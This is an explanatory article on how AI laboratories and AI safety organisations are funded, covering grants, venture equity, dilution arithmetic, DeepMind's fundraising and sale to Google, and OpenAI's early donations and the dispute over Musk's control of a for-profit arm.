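# Founder wealth and funding sources in AI laboratories and AI safety organisations

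## The kinds of money and what each one asks for

A frontier AI laboratory is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of its time. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the best known. An AI safety organisation is a nonprofit or for-profit body that works mainly to reduce serious harm from advanced AI through research, testing, policy or training people. Few organisations of either kind could fund themselves at the start. Founders, private donors, foundations, venture funds and large technology companies paid their early costs, and some of the same people have funded both laboratories and safety work.

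If two people have the same idea for an AI laboratory or AI safety organisation, access to money can decide which of them starts it and what that person builds. Its effect depends on how much the idea costs, who is willing to pay, and what the payer expects in return.

### The cost of entry

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the three months to September 2026, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). A small research nonprofit needs little beyond a few salaries. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety and also makes grants, offers $20,000 to $200,000 to fund a new project or organisation for its first six to twelve months, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The bulletin is a digest of the field's funders compiled by Manifund, a grant platform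 that is itself on the list.

Anthropic's bill overstates the cost of entry, because part of it covers running models for paying customers. The cost of training one competitive model is a closer guide. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the US Federal Trade Commission, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion and that he expected the figure to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Even $1 billion is far more than most founders could raise without selling shares. A safety nonprofit that wants to grow also needs more than its first grant. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, offers founders of new safety organisations $200,000 to $2 million at the earliest stage and considerably more later.

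### Who pays, and what they get

A founder who lives on savings owes nobody a report, a share or a vote, and nobody else can withdraw the funding. Most people's savings cover some months of rent and food but could never meet a payroll, though a few billionaires can pay for a laboratory from theirs.

Gifts from individuals leave the recipient the next most freedom. The donor gets no ownership and often no more than an annual report, though in the United States a donor to a charity can usually deduct the gift from taxable income. Many wealthy people give through a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity. The donor irrevocably puts assets into the account and later advises where they should go. A donor cannot ordinarily take back a completed gift but can attach conditions to the next one. When Lightcone Commons, a service that advises a group of donors on grants, opened in July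 2026, its tentative list of funders included Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer, with $10 million on condition that others matched it. The list also included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, with about $5 million in the first round, and $10 million over the year if things went well.

A foundation grant is money given for a purpose, with no ownership in return. The foundation usually wants a proposal, a budget and progress reports. Some grants pay only for a named project, while others provide general support, which the recipient can spend on whatever it needs. In 2025, Coefficient Giving made BlueDot a general support grant of $25.6 million over three years, whereas BlueDot's own seed grants last six to twelve months. Some funders also use regranting, in which they give a budget to other people who choose the recipients. One regrantor on Manifund's platform leads a $500,000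 fund that aims to decide within a week.

A funder's strongest influence over a recipient comes from deciding whether to renew its grant. An organisation with one large funder and a grant that ends next summer has to think about that funder's opinion well before then. Funders can also change their minds before they pay. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants on behalf of Tallinn and others, withdrew a recommendation three days after announcing it, citing public statements by the recipient that it found objectionable. It had already paid him an earlier grant, and Manifund mentions no attempt to recover that money. If a donor goes bankrupt, however, lawyers acting for the creditors may demand the return of money already paid, which is known as a clawback.

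Investors, unlike donors, receive equity in return for their money. Equity is a share of ownership that gives a claim on the company's value and often a vote. An angel investor puts personal money into a young company, and a venture capital fund does the same with money it has raised from others. Venture funds also commonly ask for a board seat and a veto over some decisions. Investors cannot demand their money back if the company disappoints them. But the money from a funding round typically lasts a year or two, and a company that is still losing money must then persuade existing or new investors to put in more.

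Venture funds also limit which ideas get money. Most of their companies return little, so they need a few that return many times the original stake. A good plan for careful research with a modest, steady income may still be useless to such a fund.

Foundations sometimes buy shares as well as making grants. Coefficient Giving invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. In October 2026 it said that by default it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, to keep its AI policy grants independent of any financial interest in the companies that policy would affect.

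A large technology company can offer sums that few venture funds can match, and it usually has a business reason to invest beyond the value of the shares. The FTC staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the partnerships of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, using internal documents the companies had to hand over and public reports up to January 2025. All three investors sell cloud computing, and all three partnerships required the laboratory to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud, which the staff call circular spending. Google had reportedly invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which had reportedly committed at least $3 billion to Google's cloud. One investor noted internally that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

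The investors got other things too, though not every partnership included every term:

- a share of the laboratory's revenue
- the right to be consulted, or to have advance notice of important decisions
- confidential figures on finances and customers
- access to some of the laboratory's technology
- a guarantee that new models would reach the investor's cloud as soon as the laboratory sold them itself

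Amazon and Google reportedly held shares without votes, but the list above is a reason to think they still had a say. A company that supplies the computers, sees the accounts and sells the product to its own customers has plenty of influence without a vote. An investor can also apply pressure without withdrawing anything, because a laboratory that has built its systems around one cloud would find it slow and expensive to move.

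Revenue, the last source, comes from customers, who get a product or service but no claim on the company. It lasts only as long as they keep buying. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), an account of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, reports that the company's operations produced net cash for the first time in the first half of 2026, $3.9 billion. Even money from customers can depend on a few companies. Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year, and nearly half of the revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. Revenue also requires something to sell, and much safety research has no obvious buyer.

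### The legal form decides which money is possible

A charity can take gifts and grants and charge for services, but it has no owners and no shares to sell to angel investors or venture funds. Its assets must be used for its charitable purpose, which reassures donors but makes it hard for the charity to change its legal form. In Delaware, where many American companies register, a nonprofit without shares cannot merge with a public benefit corporation. Charity leaders who later want investors' money therefore tend to set up a separate company, either as a subsidiary or alongside the charity.

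An ordinary company can raise money by selling shares. Its directors have traditionally had a duty to maximise value for the stockholders, according to the law firm Akin Gump's guide *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013). Some foundations fund companies, but a company has a harder time attracting gifts, since a donor who pays its costs also makes its owners richer.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that can take venture capital and list on a stock exchange. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run.

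The duty sets a low bar. A director meets it with a decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Only stockholders, not members of the public, can sue over the balance, and they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, a holding worth $2 million if that is less. The company must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted the benefit.

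The public benefit corporation form seems to protect directors more than it constrains them. In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must generally seek the best price for stockholders. According to Cooley's *Court holds Revlon duties don’t apply to PBC* (2026), a law firm's summary, a Delaware judge held in July 2026 that this test could not apply to the sale of a public benefit corporation, because its directors are legally required to balance other interests too. Directors may therefore turn down the highest bid for the sake of the mission, but the ruling does not oblige them to.

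### What three rounds do to a founder's share

When a company issues new shares, the existing owners' percentage falls, which is called dilution. A valuation is the price that a funding round puts on the whole company, either before the new money goes in (pre-money) or afterwards (post-money). The new investors' percentage is the money they put in divided by the post-money valuation.

Take an invented company whose founder starts with all 4.8 million shares.

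| Round | Price per share | New shares | Money raised | Pre-money | Post-money | Founder's share | Value of founder's shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1 | 1.2 million | $1.2 million | $4.8 million | $6 million | 80% | $4.8 million |
| Second | $10 | 1.5 million | $15 million | $60 million | $75 million | 64% | $48 million |
| Third | $100 | 2.5 million | $250 million | $750 million | $1 billion | 48% | $480 million |

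The founder never sells a share and becomes a hundred times richer, but after the third round the investors together own 52%. If every share has one vote, they can outvote the founder.

If the founder instead has $1.2 million of savings, they can buy the whole first round. They then hold 6 million shares, which is 60% of the company after the same second and third rounds. Shares are cheapest at the beginning, so a relatively small personal fortune at that point determines who controls the company when it is worth a billion dollars.

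Founders without a fortune can try to separate votes from ownership. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its November 2026 listing, sets out a single special share for a company organised by its seven co-founders. That share has 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. Another class of shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, has no votes. Investors accept such terms when they badly want to buy, and most founders raising a first round don't have investors that eager.

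A share sale dilutes existing shareholders only if the company issues new shares. Of the roughly 980 million shares sold in Anthropic's listing, about 956 million were new and the rest came from existing shareholders, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The new shares brought the company cash and lowered existing shareholders' percentages, while the sale of the rest only transferred ownership.

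### Two candidates with the same plan

In this invented example, Ana and Ben are equally able, and each wants to start a small nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Each spends $5,000 a month on living costs. Funders will want to see a pilot result first, which takes three months of full-time work. They then take three months to decide on each application, which has a one in four chance of success. Ana has $120,000 in savings, enough for two years, and Ben has none.

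Ana finishes the pilot with 21 months left, enough time for seven applications in a row. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.75⁷, or about 87%. Ben cannot afford to do the pilot, so his chance is zero. He faces a liquidity constraint, meaning he lacks the savings or credit to cover his costs before income arrives. Three months of his time would cost $15,000. His plan may well be worth far more than that, but a bank will not lend against a research proposal.

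A grant of $30,000 would give Ben six months, enough for the pilot and one application, and raise his chance to 25%. BlueDot offers grants of up to $200,000, generally starting at $20,000, to people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, and takes 12 days on average to decide. Coefficient Giving promises decisions within three months on its grants for training programmes and similar work. For somebody with no savings, a faster decision may matter more than a larger grant.

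This calculation overstates Ana's chances in one respect, because funders talk to one another and a weakness that puts off the first may put off the seventh. It understates Ben's, since he could send several applications at once. The one-in-four success rate may also be too high. When the grant programme grantmaking.ai gave away $1 million in 2026, it funded 33 of 581 applications, just under 6%. At that rate, Ana's seven attempts give her about a one-in-three chance, and Ben's single attempt gives him 6%. Economists have long disputed how much of the actual link between wealth and founding comes from this mechanism, and how much from other differences between rich and poor people.

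Savings of $120,000 would let Ana spend a year meeting investors without a salary, and refuse the first offer if its terms were bad. They would not buy a laboratory any useful amount of computing. Ben, with rent due, might take a job at an existing laboratory, or accept an angel investor's money and found a company that sells model testing to AI developers. If he founded the company, he would first build the tests that those developers will pay for.

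## DeepMind: venture capital, then a corporate parent

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything a human brain can. Hassabis was a 34-year-old neuroscientist who had earlier made video games, Legg was a researcher at University College London, and Suleyman was an entrepreneur. They could not pay for a laboratory themselves, few investors were interested in AI at the time, and they had no product in mind that might eventually repay investors.

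*The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a biography of Hassabis, is the fullest account of how DeepMind's founders raised the money. Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours and also drew on rivals and on Suleyman, who has since fallen out with Hassabis, but much of what the book reports about investors is Hassabis's own view of them. British companies have to file accounts and lists of shareholders, and DeepMind's filings confirm some of the story and cast doubt on other parts.

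### Nearly half the company for $2.3 million

In 2010 the angel investor David Gammon told the founders he was ready to invest if they came to his home and pitched to his wife and three sons, the youngest still in middle school. The family voted unanimously to invest, according to Blockworks' *Investor relations is shaping the future*, a newsletter article that retells Mallaby's chapters on funding. Hassabis told Mallaby that he could not have started the company without Gammon, though he plainly resented pitching to a fourteen-year-old.

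The first large investor was Founders Fund, the venture capital firm of PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a newspaper account based on more than 80 interviews, reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Hassabis spent a year preparing for the meeting. He knew that Thiel loved chess, and Hassabis had once been the second-best player in the world under 14. Thiel had never invested outside the United States and wanted the company to move to Silicon Valley, but Hassabis persuaded him to let it stay in London.

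According to Mallaby, Founders Fund paid $2.3 million for nearly half of DeepMind in December 2010. Metz and colleagues give almost the same sum, £1.4 million. If "nearly half" means 47%, the investment valued DeepMind at about $4.9 million post-money ($2.3 million ÷ 0.47) and about $2.6 million pre-money.

The company's filings point to a slightly better deal for the founders. In its accounts for 2012, DeepMind (2013) reported 3,386,754 ordinary shares and 2,996,998 Series A shares, the class sold to first-round investors, for the previous year. The Series A shares were 47% of the company, but Founders Fund did not own all of them. Its three holdings in DeepMind's *Annual Return* (2012) add up to 2,471,998 shares, or 39% of the company. At that percentage, $2.3 million implies a post-money valuation of about $5.9 million. "Nearly half" therefore probably refers to the combined stake of all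 the first-round investors.

The company's cash fits this reading. DeepMind's *Unaudited Financial Statements* (2012) show that the company had £1.85 million in cash in September 2011, after losing £293,373 in its first year. It must have raised about £2.1 million by then, well over the £1.4 million from Thiel's firm.

The investors got a low price at either valuation. DeepMind's *Annual Return* (2011) lists 2,222,500 shares for Hassabis, 245,000 for Legg and 157,500 for Suleyman, together 41% of the company, so the founders had lost their majority in the first round. With $2.3 million of their own, they could have bought Founders Fund's shares too and held about 80%.

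A DeepMind spokesperson later said that the founders had always held a majority on the board, but the official record doesn't support "always". According to Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, Gammon and Luke Nosek of Founders Fund joined the board in early 2011, when Hassabis was the only founder on it. Legg and Suleyman became directors that December, along with Jaan Tallinn, which gave the founders three of the five seats. Another outside director joined in June 2013, leaving the founders with three of six. Unless the company's rules gave the founders extra votes, the outside directors could have outvoted Hassabis for most of 2011 and blocked the founders once they held half the seats.

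### Atari and the third round

DeepMind sold a second round of shares between December 2011 and March 2012. Tallinn's investment fund took part in that round and the next, and ended up with about 1% of the company. By the end of 2012, investors had paid in nearly £17 million altogether.

Hassabis then needed to raise a larger sum, and he needed a better story to do it. By 2013 he had focused the company on teaching programs to play old Atari games such as Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. A program received only the pixels on the screen and the score, and had to learn by trial and error which moves raised the score. Atari games suited this method, called reinforcement learning, because each game is a small, closed world with an exact measure of success.

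The games also appealed to potential investors, many of whom had grown up playing Atari and could see at once what the program had learned. Hassabis made the games the main selling point of a third funding round, which he hoped would raise $65 million. It is hard to tell how much this changed the research. Hassabis had made games for a living and had good scientific reasons to choose them, so investors probably influenced which results the company polished and showed rather than its basic method. Investors don't seem to have pushed the company towards a product. In early 2014 the trade news site MrWeb described DeepMind as a builder of learning algorithms for e-commerce and games development, but the founders had not sold any.

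The round was nearly complete when Founders Fund, its anchor investor, broke a promise to invest $10 million. The sum was only 15% of the target, but a refusal from an existing shareholder can frighten off other investors, because that shareholder knows the company best. Hassabis found a replacement at the last moment. He told Mallaby that the company had come close to missing its payroll, and called the experience "deeply scary".

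Thiel's reasons also come from Mallaby's book. According to a *Book review* of it on the forum LessWrong, by late 2012 Thiel thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer accepts the first reason but finds the second bizarre for that year. It seems less strange given that Thiel had liked DeepMind partly because almost nobody else did. Metz and colleagues report that Google and Facebook were both trying to buy the company by the end of 2012.

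The accounts make the payroll story hard to take literally. DeepMind (2014) reported £13.7 million in cash at the end of 2012 and a loss of about £6.6 million for 2013. At that rate, it could have paid everybody for two years without new money. Hassabis may have meant that he couldn't pay the people he planned to hire, or he may remember the company as closer to running out of money than it was. The size of the round is also uncertain. The amount that shareholders had paid above the face value of their shares rose by £24.7 million in 2013, which is about $40 million rather than $65 million. The company may have raised less than it hoped, or some of the money may have bought shares from existing shareholders.

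### Why the founders sold

Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in January 2014. According to MrWeb, which cites Forbes, Google had already tried and failed to buy the company in 2012. Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, because he believed independence was the best protection against its technology becoming dangerous.

Mallaby attributes the change mostly to fundraising. Hassabis was spending half his time raising money in California, according to millicosm's *Book Review*, another review of the biography. He told Mallaby that the conversations with investors were inane. Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, told Hassabis that he could spend his career trying to build something like Google, or join Google and use its resources to build AGI. Hassabis thought this was a good argument. He said his plan was to get a great many computers and "then I'll solve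 intelligence".

Metz and colleagues give more weight to competition for researchers. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, and two of his students auctioned themselves to technology companies. DeepMind bid but soon dropped out, and Google won with a bid of $44 million, about 19 times what Founders Fund had paid for its first stake in DeepMind. A small company could not keep its best researchers for long if rivals offered that much.

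The accounts are consistent with both explanations, provided neither involves imminent bankruptcy. DeepMind had £32.0 million in the bank at the end of 2013, enough to cover nearly five years of losses at that year's rate. But its later accounts, under Google's ownership, show expenses of £38.2 million in 2014, which that money would not have covered, and £54.2 million in 2015. DeepMind could have survived on its own for several years as a small laboratory, but its founders wanted a large one.

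The LessWrong review objects that OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that an independent company could, with difficulty, raise enough money. But they are weak evidence of what an investor would have paid in 2013, because both raised their money after Google's purchase had drawn attention to the field, and some of OpenAI's backers invested because they didn't want Google to reach AGI first. The one independent offer came from Elon Musk, already a shareholder, who tried to buy DeepMind himself in early 2014 and later helped to found OpenAI as a rival. According to the review, Hassabis refused him mainly because Google had credibly promised enough computing power.

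### Who got what

Google confirmed its purchase of DeepMind in January 2014 but would not discuss the terms. *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race* (Kopytoff, 2014) put the price at $400 million to $500 million, while *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) put it at more than $500 million. Mallaby gives $650 million, as do Metz and colleagues.

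Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* lists the shareholdings at the sale, when DeepMind had 16,406,358 shares. The table gives each holder's percentage and the value of their stake at the highest and lowest reported prices, assuming Google paid the same for every share.

| Shareholder | Shares | Percentage | At $650 million | At $400 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
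| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% | $178 million | $109 million |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% | $136 million | $84 million |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% | $34 million | $21 million |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% | $29 million | $18 million |
| Elon Musk's trust | 505,051 | 3.1% | $20 million | $12 million |
| Everybody else | 6,371,137 | 38.8% | $252 million | $155 million |

Mallaby's figure for Hassabis is $136 million, which matches the calculation at $650 million. The match is weak confirmation, because anyone could get the same figure from the share register and a price of $650 million. If Hassabis himself supplied the figure, though, it rules out the lower prices. The headline in Pulse is true only if Founders Fund is compared with each founder separately, because the three founders together held 5,039,683 shares, or 30.7%.

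Hassabis's stake fell from 35% after the first round to 21% at the sale. It would have fallen below 15% if he had not received another 1.2 million shares in between, perhaps as a reward for staying. Founders Fund also added to its holding, but its first-round shares alone were worth about $98 million at the higher price, some 43 times the $2.3 million it had paid about three years earlier, in 2010.

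### The attempt to leave Google

The founders had asked for two conditions: nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee its AGI technology. Facebook offered the founders a bigger payout but refused the conditions, so they accepted a smaller payout to get them.

Google paid for DeepMind at the sale, but whether it met the conditions depended on what it did afterwards. Google owned every share, and Companies House filings show that the founders left DeepMind's board within days of the sale. If the conditions were part of the sale contract, the founders could in theory have sued over a breach, but they would have been suing their employer.

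The ethics board first met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended, and Hassabis felt that they used what they heard there to help start OpenAI. Hassabis and Suleyman still persuaded Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards taking the laboratory back out of Google, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, which draws on Mallaby's book. Lawyers and bankers worked on the separation for three years.

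According to Mallaby, the attempt lasted from 2015 to 2019. The plan included a nine-seat board and $5 billion in pledges from outsiders, a fifth of which would have come from Hoffman. The two sides got as far as a $15 billion term sheet, an outline of a deal that is normally not binding until the parties sign full contracts.

The founders' main difficulty was that they needed Google's consent and had little to offer in return. Google had bought DeepMind for its researchers, and each success made them more valuable to keep. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. By about 2017, according to the LessWrong review, there was also considerable tension between Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive. A shortage of outside money seems to have mattered less to the failure. DeepMind's staff came to cost $260 million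 a year, so $5 billion would have paid salaries at that level for about 19 years, though it would also have had to cover computing. Blockworks dates that payroll to "not long after" the sale, but it must belong to a later year, since Pulse gives £44.3 million for 2015.

The founders could still threaten to resign. Google had to take this seriously because the laboratory was worth much less without the people who ran it, which helps explain why the talks went on for years. But if they resigned, the founders would have left behind the computers, the code and any colleagues who preferred to stay. They would also have had to start raising money again, which Hassabis had sold the company to avoid.

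Talks about independence seem to have continued after the plan that Mallaby describes was dropped. The Wall Street Journal's *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy* describes years of negotiation that Google ended in April 2021. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) says the options DeepMind's managers had proposed included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind that nonprofits use. The large deal with outside money probably ended in 2019, while a more modest request remained under discussion until 2021. By then, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work, although the founders had asked for an independent board.

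Google's money gave the researchers a good deal of freedom. Unlike its rivals, DeepMind only had to persuade one owner to keep funding it. It grew from fewer than 100 people to more than 500 within about three years, and its scientists could work for years on problems with no obvious customers. Hassabis told Axios in 2026 that he felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions" about earning money, for instance from advertisements.

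Neither the ban on military work nor the independent board lasted. In May 2026 Fortune reported that DeepMind's staff in Britain had voted to unionise over military AI contracts, amid anger inside the company about a Pentagon deal. Like the founders after 2014, the staff had no votes as owners and could put pressure on Google only through their work.

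## OpenAI: from donations to outside investors

Elon Musk failed to buy DeepMind in 2014. In December 2015 he helped launch a rival laboratory, OpenAI, with Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, the software engineer Greg Brockman, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever and several others. They registered it as a nonprofit, so it had no shares that a company like Google could buy, and it depended on donations. Within four years its leaders had decided that donations could not fund the development of artificial general intelligence, and they set up a company that could take investors' money.

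### $1 billion announced, $133 million received

At the launch, the founders said funders had committed $1 billion, although OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. According to OpenAI, Musk told them by email that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless". He suggested announcing $1 billion and offered to cover whatever the other donors didn't provide.

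The news organisation ProPublica keeps a database of the annual tax returns that American charities must file. Its page *Openai Inc* shows how much OpenAI's nonprofit received and spent.

| Year | Gifts received | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | $2.6 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | $7.1 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | $2.2 million |
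| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million | $30.8 million |
| 2020 | $2.7 million | $13.0 million | $21.3 million |
| 2021 | $3,066 | $1.4 million | $19.9 million |

The gifts add up to $133.2 million, about 13% of the announced sum, and the cash total may be lower. In 2020 the nonprofit recorded $51,337 of non-cash gifts and the same amount of spending on cloud computing, so it seems to have counted donated computing as a gift. Amazon's cloud business was a major donor, and some of its gifts in earlier years may also have been computing.

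Musk wrote on X in 2023 that he had donated $100 million to OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026), he testified under oath in April 2026 that the figure was $38 million "in strict monetary terms" and that he had also contributed his reputation and ideas. The $38 million is 29% of the recorded gifts. OpenAI's figures, less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everybody else, are consistent with his testimony.

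For years outsiders had little chance of checking OpenAI's donations. Charities can leave donors' names out of the returns they publish, and some of Musk's money reached OpenAI indirectly. In 2016 the tax authorities were still processing OpenAI's application for charitable status, so the Musk Foundation gave $10 million to another young charity, which passed $10 million on to OpenAI later that year. Other donors may have used donor-advised funds, which hide the original giver. The Verge's trial report *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* lists Fidelity Charitable, which runs such funds, among the major donors.

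OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 allows a rough check on the indirect gifts. To count as a public charity, a nonprofit must show that it doesn't depend too heavily on a few private donors. OpenAI therefore had to calculate how much each private donor had given since 2016 above a threshold of 2% of its total support, or about $2.7 million. The excess for all donors together was $41.0 million. Musk says he gave $38 million, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended another $30 million in the same period. If both sums had come directly from private donors, the excess for those two alone would have been about $62.7 million ($68 million less two thresholds). So at least $21.6 million must have come through other public charities, which the calculation leaves out, or in a form that OpenAI did not record as a gift. Musk's rent payments on an office building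 for OpenAI may be an example of such unrecorded support.

### A grant with a board seat

Open Philanthropy (2017), since renamed Coefficient Giving, announced $30 million in general support for OpenAI, paid at $10 million a year for three years. The grant was more than a fifth of everything the nonprofit received through 2021. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board, giving the funder a vote that donors to a charity usually don't get. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

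OpenAI had asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with this larger proposal. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from the research it funded. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for research on alignment (making AI systems do what their designers intend), analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research.

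The page also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties matter to the case for the grant because Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw OpenAI and DeepMind as the two leading organisations of their kind "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". At least two of those advisers worked for OpenAI, so they were not independent judges of its importance, though they may well have been right about it.

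The returns for 2017 to 2021 list Karnofsky as a director, so he stayed on the board after the last payment was due. By 2020 he was one of eight voting members. The grant therefore gave Open Philanthropy a say in OpenAI's decisions but no power to block them.

### What a video game implied about costs

In 2017 OpenAI was training a program to play Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, and had begun with a simplified one-on-one version. Emails that OpenAI (2024) published during its lawsuit with Musk show how this work changed the founders' estimate of the money they needed. OpenAI was a defendant when it chose which emails to publish, but they date from years before the dispute reached court.

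In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that every Dota experiment already used more than 1,000 processor cores, and that the full game would need experiments at least ten times larger. He also expected costs to rise more generally, because engineers had learned to use hundreds of graphics chips (GPUs) together on one experiment. Until recently, extra chips had let a laboratory run more experiments but not speed up a single large one, so a university group could compete with Google. Sutskever thought that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that a competitive laboratory now needed 10 to 100 times more computing power than before.

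A month later he wanted OpenAI to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million for the hardware and $5 million to $6 million to run it for a year. Donors could have paid for that, although it would have taken more than half of the year's gifts. But Sutskever expected spending on hardware to grow exponentially every year after that, and guessed that the hardware for building AGI would cost less than $10 billion in all, a ceiling 75 times what donors gave OpenAI in six years.

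On 11 August 2017 the program beat the world's best players at the one-against-one game. Musk emailed the others that night that this was "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. Winning a simplified video game was weak evidence of what AGI would cost, and Sutskever's $10 billion was an extrapolation. He was right that costs would rise, though, and the sum now looks small. Anthropic alone spent almost that much on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026.

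### Four seats for Musk

By the summer of 2017, the founders agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company. Musk had doubted the nonprofit form from the start, telling Altman in November 2015 that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. In July 2017, according to Brockman's notes of a meeting, Musk said that a nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be. Brockman and Sutskever agreed with him, but the founders could not settle who would control the new company.

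Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, reported in September that Musk seemed "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50% and 60% of the shares. In an email to Sutskever, Musk proposed that investors in the first round, mostly Musk, would appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. The board would then grow to 12 people, or more probably 16. With 16 directors, Musk's four seats would give him a quarter of the votes. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly. He also had his wealth manager register a public benefit corporation for the purpose.

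Musk told the jury in 2026 that his majority shareholding would also have shrunk quickly as new investors came in. That is plausible, because each new round would have diluted his shares, but he could have kept his majority on the board for as long as he liked. He would have had four of the first seven seats. Under his plan the board could add a director only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two directors could have blocked a newcomer.

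On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that they had made a mistake in going along with this. They feared that Musk would keep absolute control of AGI once the company came close to building it, whatever he intended at the time. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Within ten minutes Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a start-up.

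Musk's decision hurt OpenAI because it had little in reserve. It ended 2017 with net assets of $7.1 million, about three months of spending at that year's rate. Musk had been giving every quarter. According to Brockman's notes, he complained in November 2017 that he had not expected to supply 70% of the cash. On the nonprofit's figures, 70% of the gifts in 2016 and 2017 would be about $33 million, close to the total he later stated in testimony. Altman told the court that OpenAI was running "on a shoestring". It hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 and raised just under $50 million.

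Musk then asked for more in exchange for his money. In early October, according to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever that Musk wanted two more board seats, a promise that they would not leave for some time, and an agreement not to recruit OpenAI's staff for another company. They considered but never accepted these terms. A donor who supplies most of a charity's cash can bargain almost like an investor, despite having no formal claim on it.

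### Tesla, a digital coin and the capped-profit company

Zilis asked Brockman how he expected to raise billions for a nonprofit. Brockman's notes record her view that Musk would not risk his own money or give up his plan to build a city on Mars. Musk was also pessimistic about other donors. He said he had tried hard to win over Bill Gates, who had not even stopped by the office, and that people would "run to the hills" when they saw the $10 billion.

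The founders spent the following months looking for other sources. They considered an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public, which might raise $10 billion. OpenAI says that Musk agreed to it in mid-January 2018. By the end of the month he had decided that OpenAI would lose its credibility if it went ahead. He preferred to rely on Tesla, his car company. Entrepreneur reported that he forwarded an email suggesting OpenAI should "attach to Tesla as its cash cow" and called the suggestion exactly right. OpenAI says that Tesla would have given the laboratory an immediate budget of $1 billion, but the laboratory's researchers did not want to work there.

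Brockman had meanwhile been sounding out rich people, and on 31 January he told Musk that they had some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". The simplest explanation for OpenAI's turn to outside investors may be that these people were willing to put in much more money if they could expect a return.

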